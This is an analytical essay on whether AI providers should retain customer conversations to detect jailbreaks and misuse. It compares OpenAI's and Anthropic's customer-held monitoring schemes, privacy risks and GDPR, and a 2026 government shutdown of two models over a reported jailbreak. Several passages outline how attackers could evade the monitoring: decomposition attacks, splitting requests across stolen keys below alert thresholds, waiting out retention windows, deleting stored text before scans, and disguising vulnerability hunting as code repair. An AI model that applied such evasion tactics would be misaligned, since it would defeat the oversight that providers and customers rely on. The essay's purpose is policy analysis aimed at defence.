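Steven Swift of Suzu Labs went further than Strand, telling the magazine that building adequate safeguards without such logs is basically impossible. That overstates the case, because Anthropic's researchers built effective classifiers from synthetic conversations. His claim is more plausible for novel abuse, which synthetic examples may not include.

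The comparison with ordinary logs supports keeping records, but it is less useful for deciding who should hold them. A company's email and database logs are mostly records of its own staff and systems, and the company decides who reads them. Under Anthropic's rule, a supplier keeps records of what its customers do and uses them partly to police those customers. Companies accept something like this from banks and card networks, but it needs a justification beyond the comparison with ordinary logs.

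### Does detection need the full text?

Anthropic explains Best-of-N in more detail than any other attack, but it is the worst example for justifying 30-day retention, because a live count of blocked requests could reveal many such attacks.

The provider may not need full text to detect some coordinated misuse either. TryHackMe, a cybersecurity training site, examined how Anthropic detected campaigns that collected huge numbers of Claude's answers in order to copy the model. It concluded that the key signals came from patterns in the traffic rather than the content of individual prompts. A prompt that looks innocent alone becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send it tens of thousands of times, especially if their timing is synchronised. A provider could spot identical prompts by storing a short fingerprint of each one.

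Stolen credentials can be hard to detect from metadata alone. A jump in usage at three in the morning would show up, but a careful thief could keep to the customer's normal hours and volume, so that only the subject of the requests would look odd. To recognise a decomposition attack, the provider needs at least a summary of each request's purpose, and possibly the exact wording.

Anthropic's best argument against keeping only suspicious text is that the provider doesn't yet know which text is suspicious. Houze's hypothetical attacker asks a reasonable question about a software weakness, and it becomes worrying only when later questions arrive. By then, the provider may already have deleted the first question. Summaries might preserve enough information, but whoever designs them has to guess in advance what will matter. There is a real case for keeping full text, but it rests much more on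 decomposition attacks, unknown jailbreaks and broken classifiers than on best-of-N attacks.

### Why 30 days?

Anthropic argues that it must keep data for a "meaningful period", but doesn't explain why that period should be 30 days. It already stored ordinary API text for up to 30 days, so it may have extended its existing terms to the customers who had been exempt. That would be easy to administer, but the 30-day period would have little to do with how long attacks last. An automated best-of-N attack can finish in minutes, while an espionage campaign might go on for months.

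*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* contains one argument that could support keeping conversations for several weeks. Anthropic thinks someone would need repeated help over weeks to get much closer to a biological weapon. If so, one day of records would be far too little. thezvi disagrees with the premise, because someone stuck on one step might need only one good answer. In that case no storage period would help, and real-time safeguards would have to stop the request.

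Attackers can also plan around a fixed period. If they wait 31 days between two parts of a task, Anthropic will normally have deleted the first part before the second arrives. Anthropic could reduce this problem by keeping scores or summaries for longer than the text, as it already does with the scores of flagged business chats. But if scores can often replace the text over long periods, they might sometimes replace it over short ones too, and the provider could perhaps delete the text after a week. Anthropic's explanation of the rule does not compare different periods.

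### Who has to hold the text?

Anthropic's later decisions suggest that it doesn't need to hold the text itself. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after it began. Customers hold the text under the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but Anthropic still calls its safeguards "state-of-the-art", so it evidently doesn't think that moving the text makes detection much worse. On Bedrock, Amazon already stores the text.

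The transition fits Anthropic's case less well. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models without having any text stored. Anthropic limits this exemption to customers' internal business applications and can withdraw it if it finds misuse. Anthropic may reasonably consider these customers safer than most, but criminals can still steal their keys, and that risk was the best reason for applying the rule to them.

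Keeping conversations has some advantages for the provider. Suppose one group uses keys stolen from ten companies. Each company's records contain only part of the attack, so someone has to compare information from all ten to see its full extent. The provider is well placed to do this, though alerts or fingerprints might be enough without the conversations themselves. A provider with its own copy can also investigate when the customer is the suspect, or when the customer's security team ignores a warning.

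Donald McFarlane, a board member at the security company Xcape, told Global Security Mag that holding data should not be treated as owning it. He said a provider given data should have duties like those of someone looking after another person's property, including not keeping it beyond the agreed purpose. He also warned that thousands of ordinary interactions can together reveal something very sensitive about a company. Anthropic wants to store conversations for much the same reason, because it hopes to learn things from many requests that it could not learn from one.

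### No measured effect on jailbreaks

In its published reasons for the rule, Anthropic does not report any measured reduction in attack success, per attempt or per harmful task. It also doesn't say there how many jailbreaks it found by reading stored text, or how many further attempts it prevented by closing accounts.

The company could provide much of this evidence without exposing any customer. It could check how many of the attacks it caught by looking across requests it would still have caught with only metadata, or with seven days of text. It could also count the harmful answers each attacker received before and after detection. If most of the harm came before detection, even perfect records would have done little to stop that attacker.

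## The case for detecting misuse without the provider holding the text

OpenAI and, since September, Anthropic think a provider can look for misuse across many requests without keeping its customers' conversations. Software has to read earlier requests together with new ones, but the text can be stored outside the provider's servers, and the provider's staff don't need access to it.

Even if the provider doesn't hold the text, someone still has to store it to detect misuse. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. He saw the August dispute as a disagreement about custody. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case material and the vendor to keep the alert. Anthropic has since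 moved close to OpenAI's position. In both companies' new systems, "zero data retention" means the provider keeps no text, but the customer may keep weeks of it.

Moving the text to the customer also changes who reviews it. Anthropic still thinks a human reviewer is useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, but many customers told it that the reviewer had to be one of their own employees. Those employees may also be better at reviewing. For example, a bank's security team knows whether the bank hired someone to attack its systems that week, which an outside reviewer could hardly tell from a transcript.

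### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026. It is for businesses, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, it excludes ChatGPT's consumer plans.

After the existing live checks, the prompt and response go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's API documentation requires this storage for combining ZDR with PSP, so a customer that stores nothing can't combine them. In August, OpenAI was also developing a version that would keep the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

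Automated systems then analyze related interactions together. They look for people who repeatedly probe the safeguards or coordinate across accounts, and for AI agents that keep going after the user has told them to stop. When they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can restrict the customer's access on that basis. The customer can investigate using its own records and can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text if it wants to appeal.

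Customer-held keys offer limited protection because some software has to decrypt the text before a language model can practically analyse it. OpenAI requires customers of its existing, separate product for customer-managed keys to let it call the encrypt and decrypt functions of their key systems. If PSP works similarly, the customer can cut off access at any time, but until then its privacy depends on which programs can make those calls and who can change those programs.

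Sai Deep Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on this, wants technical guarantees stronger than a written policy. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, he discusses two techniques that could provide them. Confidential computing runs a program in an isolated hardware environment that the machine's operator can't see into. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. He also lists problems with such designs, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

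OpenAI is testing confidential computing in a companion product, Private Inference, which is meant to hide text from the company even while the model is answering. It was still in closed alpha in late November. PSP is further along, and its rollout began in September, as OpenAI had promised, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper, and the API documentation now refers customers to it and to a setup guide.

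The documentation also describes a fallback called Private Retention. When OpenAI withdraws ZDR from a customer for a particular model, it can keep that customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Its staff may not read these logs unless the law requires it. For its main text interfaces, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. So OpenAI objects mainly to people reading the text, rather than to storing it.

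### Acting on an alert without the text

OpenAI has to decide what to do about a customer based only on the category and severity of the suspected misuse. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out in August that the company had said little about how it would handle false positives.

False alarms could easily outnumber the real cases. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is an attacker, and the system flags 90% of attackers and one in a thousand honest customers. Among 10,000 customers, it would flag about ten honest ones and probably the attacker, so more than 90% of its alerts would be wrong. These rates are invented, and OpenAI gave no real ones in its preview, but any search for rare misuse has this problem.

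A reviewer who could read the text could quickly clear many of the ten. Without the text, OpenAI can restrict all eleven customers, ask each for an explanation, or act only on the most severe alerts. A customer that loses access by mistake can appeal, but the obvious way to prove its innocence is to hand over the conversations it bought ZDR to keep private.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

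Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November. More than 100 customers had advised on the design, and Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had tried it privately.

Under EFS, prompts and outputs go to the customer's own account with Amazon's or Google's storage service, and the temporary copies made along the way are promptly deleted. Support for Microsoft's Foundry is still to come. The customer holds the encryption keys, sets the access rules and keeps the log of who has opened what. In September, The Stack reported that customers would store data under their own retention policies, but Metz reported in November that they still had to keep it for 30 days.

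Anthropic's software then scans the stored text for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or stolen credentials. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, described "occasional 15-minute scans" to Metz. It is unclear from this description how far apart the scans are or how much history each one covers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) had already asked in September how much history is covered, since an attacker could spread requests over a longer period than a scan examines.

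When a scan finds something, the software creates a Safety Case. It contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. The customer's security team looks up those transcripts, decides what to do and reports back to Anthropic. The September announcement mentioned alerts only to customers, but in the beta Anthropic also receives an alert and some metadata, though it can't open the transcripts.

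Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, though customers pay their cloud company for storage and data transfer. They also need staff to review the alerts, because unread alerts don't stop misuse. A large bank already has such a team, but a small software company may not.

### The temporary ZDR option

To cover the period before EFS was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1, and added Fable 5.2 when it came out in November. The Mythos models are not included. Customers can ask to be considered, or Anthropic or their cloud provider may approach them. The option covers a customer's internal applications, but some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic.

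In late November, Anthropic still offered this option and described it as a limited-time transition to EFS. Some customers have therefore used the Fable models for nearly three months without the cross-request monitoring that Anthropic considers essential. Anthropic can't go back and look for attacks it missed, because nobody was required to keep the text. This makes the period a poor natural experiment, since few known incidents among these customers could mean either that there were few attacks or that nobody noticed them.

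### The two systems side by side

The table assumes that the OpenAI customer has ZDR and that the Anthropic customer has chosen all three parts of EFS, which are its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review. Customers can choose each part separately.

| | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Infrastructure the customer controls | The customer's Amazon or Google cloud account |
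| Keys | Customer | Customer |
| Reviewer | OpenAI's automated systems, then the customer's staff | Anthropic's software, sometimes run by the cloud company, then the customer's staff |
| Recipient of alerts | Customer gets the full alert; OpenAI gets category and severity | Customer gets a Safety Case; Anthropic gets an alert and metadata |
| Enforcement | OpenAI decides from its limited signal; the customer can appeal | Customer decides on its response and reports back; Anthropic has not said when it would step in |

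The systems differ most in enforcement. OpenAI says it may act against a customer based on an alert. According to its announcement, Anthropic leaves the response to the customer, though it presumably keeps its usual right to suspend anyone who breaks its usage policy.

### When the customer is the attacker

Sending the alert to a company's security team works well when the company is honest and one employee misuses the model, because the team knows who the employee is and can take away their access the same day. But the alert goes to the attacker if the company itself is misusing the model, or if a criminal controls both its cloud account and its access key.

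A customer who was misusing the model would learn that they had been caught and, from the transcript IDs in a Safety Case, which conversations were flagged. They could then change their approach and see whether the next scan flags it. They could also tell Anthropic that the alert was a false positive, and Anthropic would have no text to check this against. OpenAI's customers also receive full alerts, so they would get the same kind of feedback, but OpenAI can at least suspend them without consulting them.

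An attacker who controls the storage might also delete the incriminating text before a scan reaches it. The provider could detect this by keeping a short fingerprint of each exchange and later checking that the stored copy still matches. This would show whether text was missing or altered without revealing what it said. Neither company described such a check when it announced its system.

Both companies can resume storing the conversations of a customer they distrust. Besides Private Retention, OpenAI can use what it calls Safety Retention, under which its staff may read flagged content. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, so a guilty customer would have time to stop or move elsewhere. Anthropic can withdraw the temporary ZDR option after misuse, which would put the customer back under the standard rule. Neither step lets the provider recover the conversations that made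 it suspicious.

Vetting makes this case less likely, since providers choose which businesses get these terms, but it does little about resellers. A company that builds a coding assistant on Claude may have thousands of users whom Anthropic has never vetted. Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, praised EFS on Anthropic's page because its customers' data and identities would stay with Cognition. Anthropic might then see suspicious activity at Cognition without being able to tell which customer was behind it.

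### When the attack is spread over several organisations

Anthropic originally argued that it had to store data to correlate requests across accounts. Under EFS, each customer's text is stored separately under its own keys. Accounts within one company are still easy to compare, but comparing accounts across customers, such as a bank and a hospital, requires some information about each to leave that customer's storage.

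Alerts are one kind of information a provider can use to detect misuse without reading the text. If ten companies produce the same unusual alert in one afternoon, the provider could suspect that a single group is using stolen keys from all ten, and could warn them. But an attacker can try to stay below the level that triggers an alert. Suppose the system flags a customer after five related requests. Someone with keys from ten companies could send four requests through each, 40 in total, without triggering an alert.

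The provider could catch this by also collecting weaker signals, such as a low suspicion score for each request or a fingerprint of its wording. The more of these it collects, the more it learns about honest customers, so customers would lose some of the privacy they gained by storing the text themselves. Account metadata would help too, and ZDR doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI's terms exclude only customers' content from its abuse logs. One internet address using keys from ten unrelated companies would be suspicious whatever the requests contained.

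Attackers can also split their activity across cloud platforms. If they use one key on Bedrock and another on Google's cloud, each company runs its own safeguards and neither has the other's data. Anthropic's alerts may be the only place where the two halves of the attack can be linked.

OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that led it to build PSP, and Anthropic cites the operation against roughly 50 organisations to explain EFS. But those organisations were the attack's targets, not necessarily the customers whose accounts the attackers used. The example shows why it helps to connect one attacker's sessions, but not that EFS can connect traffic from different customers. Neither announcement explains how the company's system would do this.

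### When nobody at the provider can read a new technique

The third difficulty is blocking a new jailbreak technique after it has worked, because the provider's engineers usually need to see examples of it. Under both systems, those examples are in a customer's storage, and the engineers may know only that something in the cyber category happened there.

OpenAI lets customers choose to share material to support an investigation into verified abuse, and Anthropic asks customers to report back on flagged transcripts. Many would probably help, especially if their key had been stolen. But a law firm may not be allowed to share the conversation, and its security staff may not recognise what was new about the jailbreak. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic doesn't train classifiers on the stored text, so even the software that finds a new attack can't learn from it directly.

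Not holding some business customers' text may weaken detection only modestly. Providers still hold text from consumers and from businesses on standard terms, and they can pay red teamers to look for jailbreaks. A technique that works on a bank's account will generally work on an ordinary one too, and attackers who share it will probably leave examples where the provider can read them. The provider is most likely to miss a technique that a skilled group keeps to itself and uses only through stolen business keys, and Anthropic's June rule was supposed to catch such groups.

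If customers store the text, old conversations can still be searched for newly discovered jailbreaks. When a red teamer reports a jailbreak to Anthropic, it could write a detector and have the software search everything that customers stored in the past 30 days. The search could find attacks that the original scans missed, and no employee would have to read a conversation. Ordinary ZDR makes this impossible because the text no longer exists.

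Such a search requires a change to the software that reads customers' text, which is presumably one reason Tetali lists updates as a problem. A provider that can change this software could make it copy the text out. Remote attestation would let customers refuse to release their keys to any version they hadn't approved. But if a thousand customers had to approve each new detector, some would take weeks, and the attacker could keep using the jailbreak against them in the meantime. If the provider could update the software without approval, customers would have to trust its promise about what the new version does, much as they had to trust its promises about text on its own servers.

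## The case against relying on retention

A thief or a court can obtain any conversation a provider has stored, even one that never helps catch an attacker. Critics of retention think this risk outweighs what they see as a small gain in safety. They argue that many jailbreaks cause harm before anyone reviews the records, and that determined attackers can use other systems. The privacy risks are better documented than the safety gain, but they don't show that retention fails to reduce jailbreaks. The best-known evidence of leaks also mostly concerns something other than stored logs.

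### What a thief could find

People put a lot of confidential material into prompts. Harmonic Security analysed a million prompts and 20,000 files that British and American employees had sent to AI tools. More than 4% of the prompts and nearly 22% of the files contained sensitive information, most often proprietary code, according to SC Media's *Almost a quarter of the files workers upload to AI*. Harmonic sells security software, so it has an interest in high numbers. If its figures are roughly right, a company that sends 100,000 prompts a month would have about 4,000 sensitive prompts in a 30-day archive.

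An archive also increases how much a single break-in can expose. An intruder with an hour's access to a 30-day archive might get a month of conversations, while copying live traffic for a whole day yields only that day's. The newsletter Last Week in AI reported a breach at Chat & Ask AI, an app with more than 50 million users, that exposed 300 million messages. A large AI developer is probably better protected than an app maker, but its archive would also attract more skilled thieves.

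### Two million prompts with bait in them

HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security firm Dragos, tested what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. His team planted traceable secrets in about two million prompts. The secrets included web addresses, links to private code repositories and keys to Amazon cloud accounts that Dragos controlled, and no legitimate system had a reason to use them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the team found three breached providers, stolen prompts and zero-data-retention (ZDR) settings that had been ignored.

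The experiment ran from July to November 2026. Each secret went to one provider in one request, so if anyone used it later, the team knew which route had leaked it. Moore also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared which secrets people later used, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*.

A business may send its prompts to a router, a company that forwards each one to another company that hosts the model, often the cheapest host. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) traced about 2,000 of these routes. Many were longer than a customer would expect, and several hundred ran through a system that nobody could identify.

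None of the three breached hosting companies knew about the breach until Dragos told them. In the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred Amazon keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's services. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that some resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with standard logging tools, without breaking into anything.

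Moore also found that systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret links in more than half of the requests sent to its models from July to October. For requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR, the share was about two-thirds, so the setting evidently did not protect customers. In response, the router company OpenRouter dropped three hosting companies and removed 125 endpoints from its ZDR list until they pass checks, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

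These thefts are weaker evidence against Anthropic's 30-day rule than they look. One breached provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, and Moore inferred that the thieves were copying prompts as they arrived, which would have worked even if the provider had deleted everything a second later. The leaks were also concentrated among intermediaries and smaller hosts. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* cautions that the experiment does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations, and Moore advises customers who can't host a model to deal directly with a major provider.

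The experiment gives customers good reason to distrust privacy promises they can't check. It also suggests that some hosts wouldn't notice a thief copying an archive, since they didn't notice one copying their live traffic.

Stolen prompts could make jailbreaks easier. The thieves used Dragos's keys to try to activate AI models on Amazon Bedrock. If they stole an archive of prompts containing real keys, they could send jailbreaks from other people's accounts. A provider could prevent much of this by removing anything that looks like a key before storing the text, as Moore advises customers to do before sending it.

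### Courts and governments

Until September 2025, a court order in the New York Times lawsuit required OpenAI to keep deleted chats, even though most of its users had no part in the dispute. The software company Axoflow considers zero data retention (ZDR) the only reliable protection against such orders, because a court can't make a provider preserve text it never stored.

A business that gave up ZDR to use Fable 5 under the June rule therefore also gave up this protection. Storing the text in the customer's own cloud account doesn't remove the risk, since a court can order the customer to preserve records too. But the customer would then deal with the court directly.

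Governments might also want access to the logs. Donald McFarlane of Xcape told Global Security Mag that moving people's papers into AI logs should not make it easier for a government to get them without proper legal process. Forrester connected Anthropic's 30-day retention period with a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release, and called safety monitoring and possible government access "now adjacent concepts". But the White House framework is voluntary, and Forrester describes it as covering models rather than customers' conversations, so the connection seems weak.

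### The customers who held back

Several large companies have limited their use of Anthropic's models. Microsoft restricted internal use after the June rule, according to CX Today. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported growing worry among companies that AI developers could learn from their intellectual property. According to NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears*, Palantir wanted an irrevocable promise of zero data retention before it would offer Anthropic's models through its own software, and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Much of this reporting relies on unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

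Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* gives further examples from the same report. The drug company Novo Nordisk still uses Claude for some tasks but does not give it proprietary data. A large American electricity company planned to test whether Fable could run its core power infrastructure, but cancelled the test when Anthropic would not make an irrevocable promise of zero data retention (ZDR).

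Anthropic had already announced its temporary ZDR option when these reports appeared, but it can withdraw the option after misuse. If Anthropic made the option irrevocable, it could not start storing a customer's text even after finding that criminals were using that customer's key. Such a commitment seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own argument for monitoring.

Retention was only one of these companies' worries. Many feared that the AI developers would train on their data, which Anthropic and OpenAI both say they don't do by default. The telecoms company C Spire has contracts that rule out training but was still uneasy about the technical usage data that both developers collect. Some customers would therefore object even if a provider kept only counts and metadata.

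Losing such customers probably does little to reduce misuse, because an electricity company is an unlikely source of jailbreaks. But it can weaken defence. Booz Allen's security staff, for example, now have to do some of their work without Anthropic's commercial model, while attackers don't have to worry about anyone's data policy.

### Data minimisation in EU law

CX Today oversimplified when it reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, so it does not apply to a secret chemical formula. It also permits an organisation to store personal data when it has a lawful reason and the storage is necessary.

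Article 5 requires an organisation to specify why it is collecting personal data (purpose limitation), collect no more than that purpose requires (data minimisation), and keep the data in identifiable form no longer than necessary (storage limitation). The purpose has to be fairly specific. The handbook AI Engineer says "improve the product" is usually too broad to guide engineers, because studying recurring defects and training a model are different activities. "Safety" is arguably too broad as well, because finding stolen keys, retraining classifiers and correcting false positives are separate purposes, and each may need a different amount of data for a different length of time.

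A provider would probably rely on the GDPR's "legitimate interests" basis. It would have to show that its interest is genuine, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the rights of the people whose data it holds don't outweigh it. Recital 49 recognises network and information security as such an interest, to the extent that the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". Detecting a stolen access key fits this well. Stopping a paying customer from getting help with a weapon is also a legitimate aim, but it is less obviously network security, so the provider would have to justify it separately.

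The harder test is showing that a 30-day archive is necessary. The provider would have to explain why keeping counts of blocked requests, a week of text or a month of summaries would not be enough. Anthropic's move to customer-held storage makes it harder to argue that the company needs its own copy.

An organisation needs an additional ground from a fixed list to process health data and other especially sensitive categories of data, and legitimate interests is not on that list. A hospital therefore has a stronger objection to the 30-day rule than a software company does.

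None of this bans retention. A provider would have a good case if it could show how many serious attacks it caught only because it had the full text. To judge whether retention is necessary, a regulator would need much the same evidence as someone asking whether it reduces jailbreaks.

### Records that come too late

Attackers who automate their work can finish before anyone checks the logs. McDaniel cites a case Microsoft observed, in which an AI agent went from scanning the code-sharing site GitHub to taking secrets from a company's cloud storage in around five minutes. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells tools to keep secrets out of prompts, but the example illustrates the problem fairly. Even if a provider checked its logs every 15 minutes, an attack that fast could start and finish between checks.

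In 2024, the security firm Permiso leaked a key to its own Amazon Bedrock account to see who would use it. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that attackers tried the key within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, when they sent more than 75,000 prompts in two days. By then, logs kept for only 30 days would no longer have included the first attempts.

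AWS spotted the leaked key on GitHub and warned Permiso the day it leaked, without needing any stored conversations. It placed a quarantine policy on the key a few weeks later, apparently just before the heavy use began, so the quarantine can't have blocked everything. An earlier and more complete block would have helped more than keeping conversations for longer. AWS pointed out that Permiso had deliberately ignored good security practice, and a real customer might have cancelled the key after the warning.

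The same experiment also supports keeping text. Permiso had logged prompts and responses, which is how it learned that the attackers were apparently using jailbroken models to run a sexual roleplay service. A small percentage of the content involved child sexual abuse. A simple count would have shown 75,000 prompts from an account that normally sent none, which is enough reason to block a key, but not that the models had been jailbroken.

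Late detection also does less damage when an attacker needs the model for weeks. A provider that detects the attacker on the third day has already answered some requests but can still refuse the rest.

### How much live checks can cover

Critics would rather focus on blocking requests as they arrive. Cisco's researchers found that jailbreaks of commercial models succeeded more often over several turns than in a single one, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A provider can watch for multi-turn jailbreaks without an archive, because the software normally sends the earlier part of a conversation back to the model with each new message. A live classifier can read all of it if it is designed to.

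The added benefit of retention therefore depends on the form that serious misuse usually takes. If it mostly consists of repeated attempts and long conversations, live checks can deal with much of it. But a provider that deletes everything would miss skilled attackers, the people it most wants to stop, if they mostly spread their requests over separate conversations or use jailbreaks that the classifiers don't recognise.

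ProcessOnline's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* reports that Dragos advises operators of industrial equipment to detect intruders on their networks as well as try to keep them out, because prevention-only strategies will become less effective as AI models improve. This supports monitoring in general, but an electricity company can monitor its own network without an AI provider storing anyone's prompts.

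### Attackers who go elsewhere

An attacker who expects to be watched can use someone else's account. Tom's Hardware has described Chinese proxy networks, known as "transfer stations", that resell cheap access to Claude. They keep prices low partly by using stolen credentials, and they collect their users' prompts to sell as training data. If many buyers share one account, the provider may have trouble telling which requests came from the same buyer. Banning the account would also do little to stop the attacker, since the reseller can supply another.

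An attacker can have many accounts. Anthropic identified roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to Chinese AI laboratories. Someone who controlled that many could make 1.2 million jailbreak attempts at 50 per account. These accounts were used in the campaigns to copy Claude, so they don't show that jailbreakers have the same resources, and Anthropic did find them.

A thief with a ZDR customer's key can avoid the 30-day rule by choosing an older Claude model, though the help will be less capable. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that some older models lack the newer safeguards, which makes abuse of them more common. He expected providers to extend the rule to these models.

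When someone downloads an open model and runs it on their own computers, nobody else can see the prompts, ban the user or add a classifier afterwards. Northrop Grumman, an aerospace company, runs such models on servers cut off from outside networks to protect its secrets, and a criminal can do the same to avoid being caught. The user can also retrain the model to stop refusing, and then doesn't need a jailbreak.

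Retention prevents less harm if it drives attackers towards models without it, but the same is true of live classifiers. Attackers who give up on Fable 5 still lose something if the model they download is worse at the task. How much they lose depends on the gap between the best monitored models and the best downloadable ones. If that gap closes for a particular kind of attack, even keeping every conversation for a year might do little to prevent it.

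## Why governments treat jailbreaks as a security concern

A jailbreak concerns a government when the underlying model can do things that few people could do without it. Claude Fable 5 differs from Claude Mythos 5 mainly in its safeguards, and only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anyone who fully jailbroke Fable 5 would therefore have roughly what those partners have, without being vetted. In June 2026 the US government responded to a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 with export controls, which it normally uses to keep sensitive technology from foreign militaries. Anthropic shut off both models worldwide for more than two weeks.

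### When a refusal becomes a security barrier

AI companies reason similarly in their own policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers set capability thresholds and add safeguards once a model could enable serious harm without them. By this reasoning, a serious jailbreak returns the model to a state its developer considered too dangerous to release.

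Leading models are now capable enough for jailbreaks to be a security concern. In testimony for a hearing on 4 June, Meserole (2026) pointed out that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, which tests whether an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws by itself. He said this continued a long trend and was not a sudden jump. If so, weaker models will probably catch up before long, and the safeguards on any one model can keep attackers from getting these capabilities only until then.

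The same argument applies to biological weapons, where a mistake is harder to undo. A software company can send out an update once someone reports a flaw, but there is no equivalent fix for a pathogen.

Someone who steals a weapon design keeps it, but a jailbroken model normally stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can still block the technique, ban the user or switch the model off. This gives governments a reason to care whether providers notice misuse, as well as whether they prevent it.

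### From the launch to the shutdown

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, a week before the launch. According to S&P Global (2026), the order directs federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. (This period is unrelated to Anthropic's 30-day storage rule.) Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities.

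Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass the models' safeguards by presenting the search for software vulnerabilities as ordinary code repair. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding on to the White House, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

Accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June differ. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an unnamed senior official as saying that Anthropic had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic told the outlet that officials gave no details in the first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,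 had been hard to reach.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. According to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The rule covered "deemed exports", which are transfers of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, so it applied to a French engineer in Chicago, for example, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

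Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It warned customers to look for internal tools that sent requests to Fable 5 automatically, since a foreign employee might unknowingly be using the model through one.

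Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, with an extra classifier aimed at the method Amazon had reported.

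### The government's reasons

The letter of 12 June gave no explanation, but it cited laws that let the government restrict civilian technology that a hostile country's military could use for intelligence. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, members of Congress identified the legal instrument as an "is informed" letter, according to Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). The department uses such letters to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence.

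The fullest official explanation came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. According to S&P Global, he told a House hearing that the decision had not rested on a phone call and that officials had assessed the danger of the model spreading. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said they didn't need to. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department, but he didn't describe what it had found.

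Unnamed officials made a much more serious claim, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. If that was true, the government had good reason to act quickly. Even if officials only suspected it, they could have argued that a short shutdown would do less harm than leaving a powerful hacking tool open to the public while they investigated. But nobody has published evidence for the claim, and Kessler did not repeat it in the testimony that S&P Global reported.

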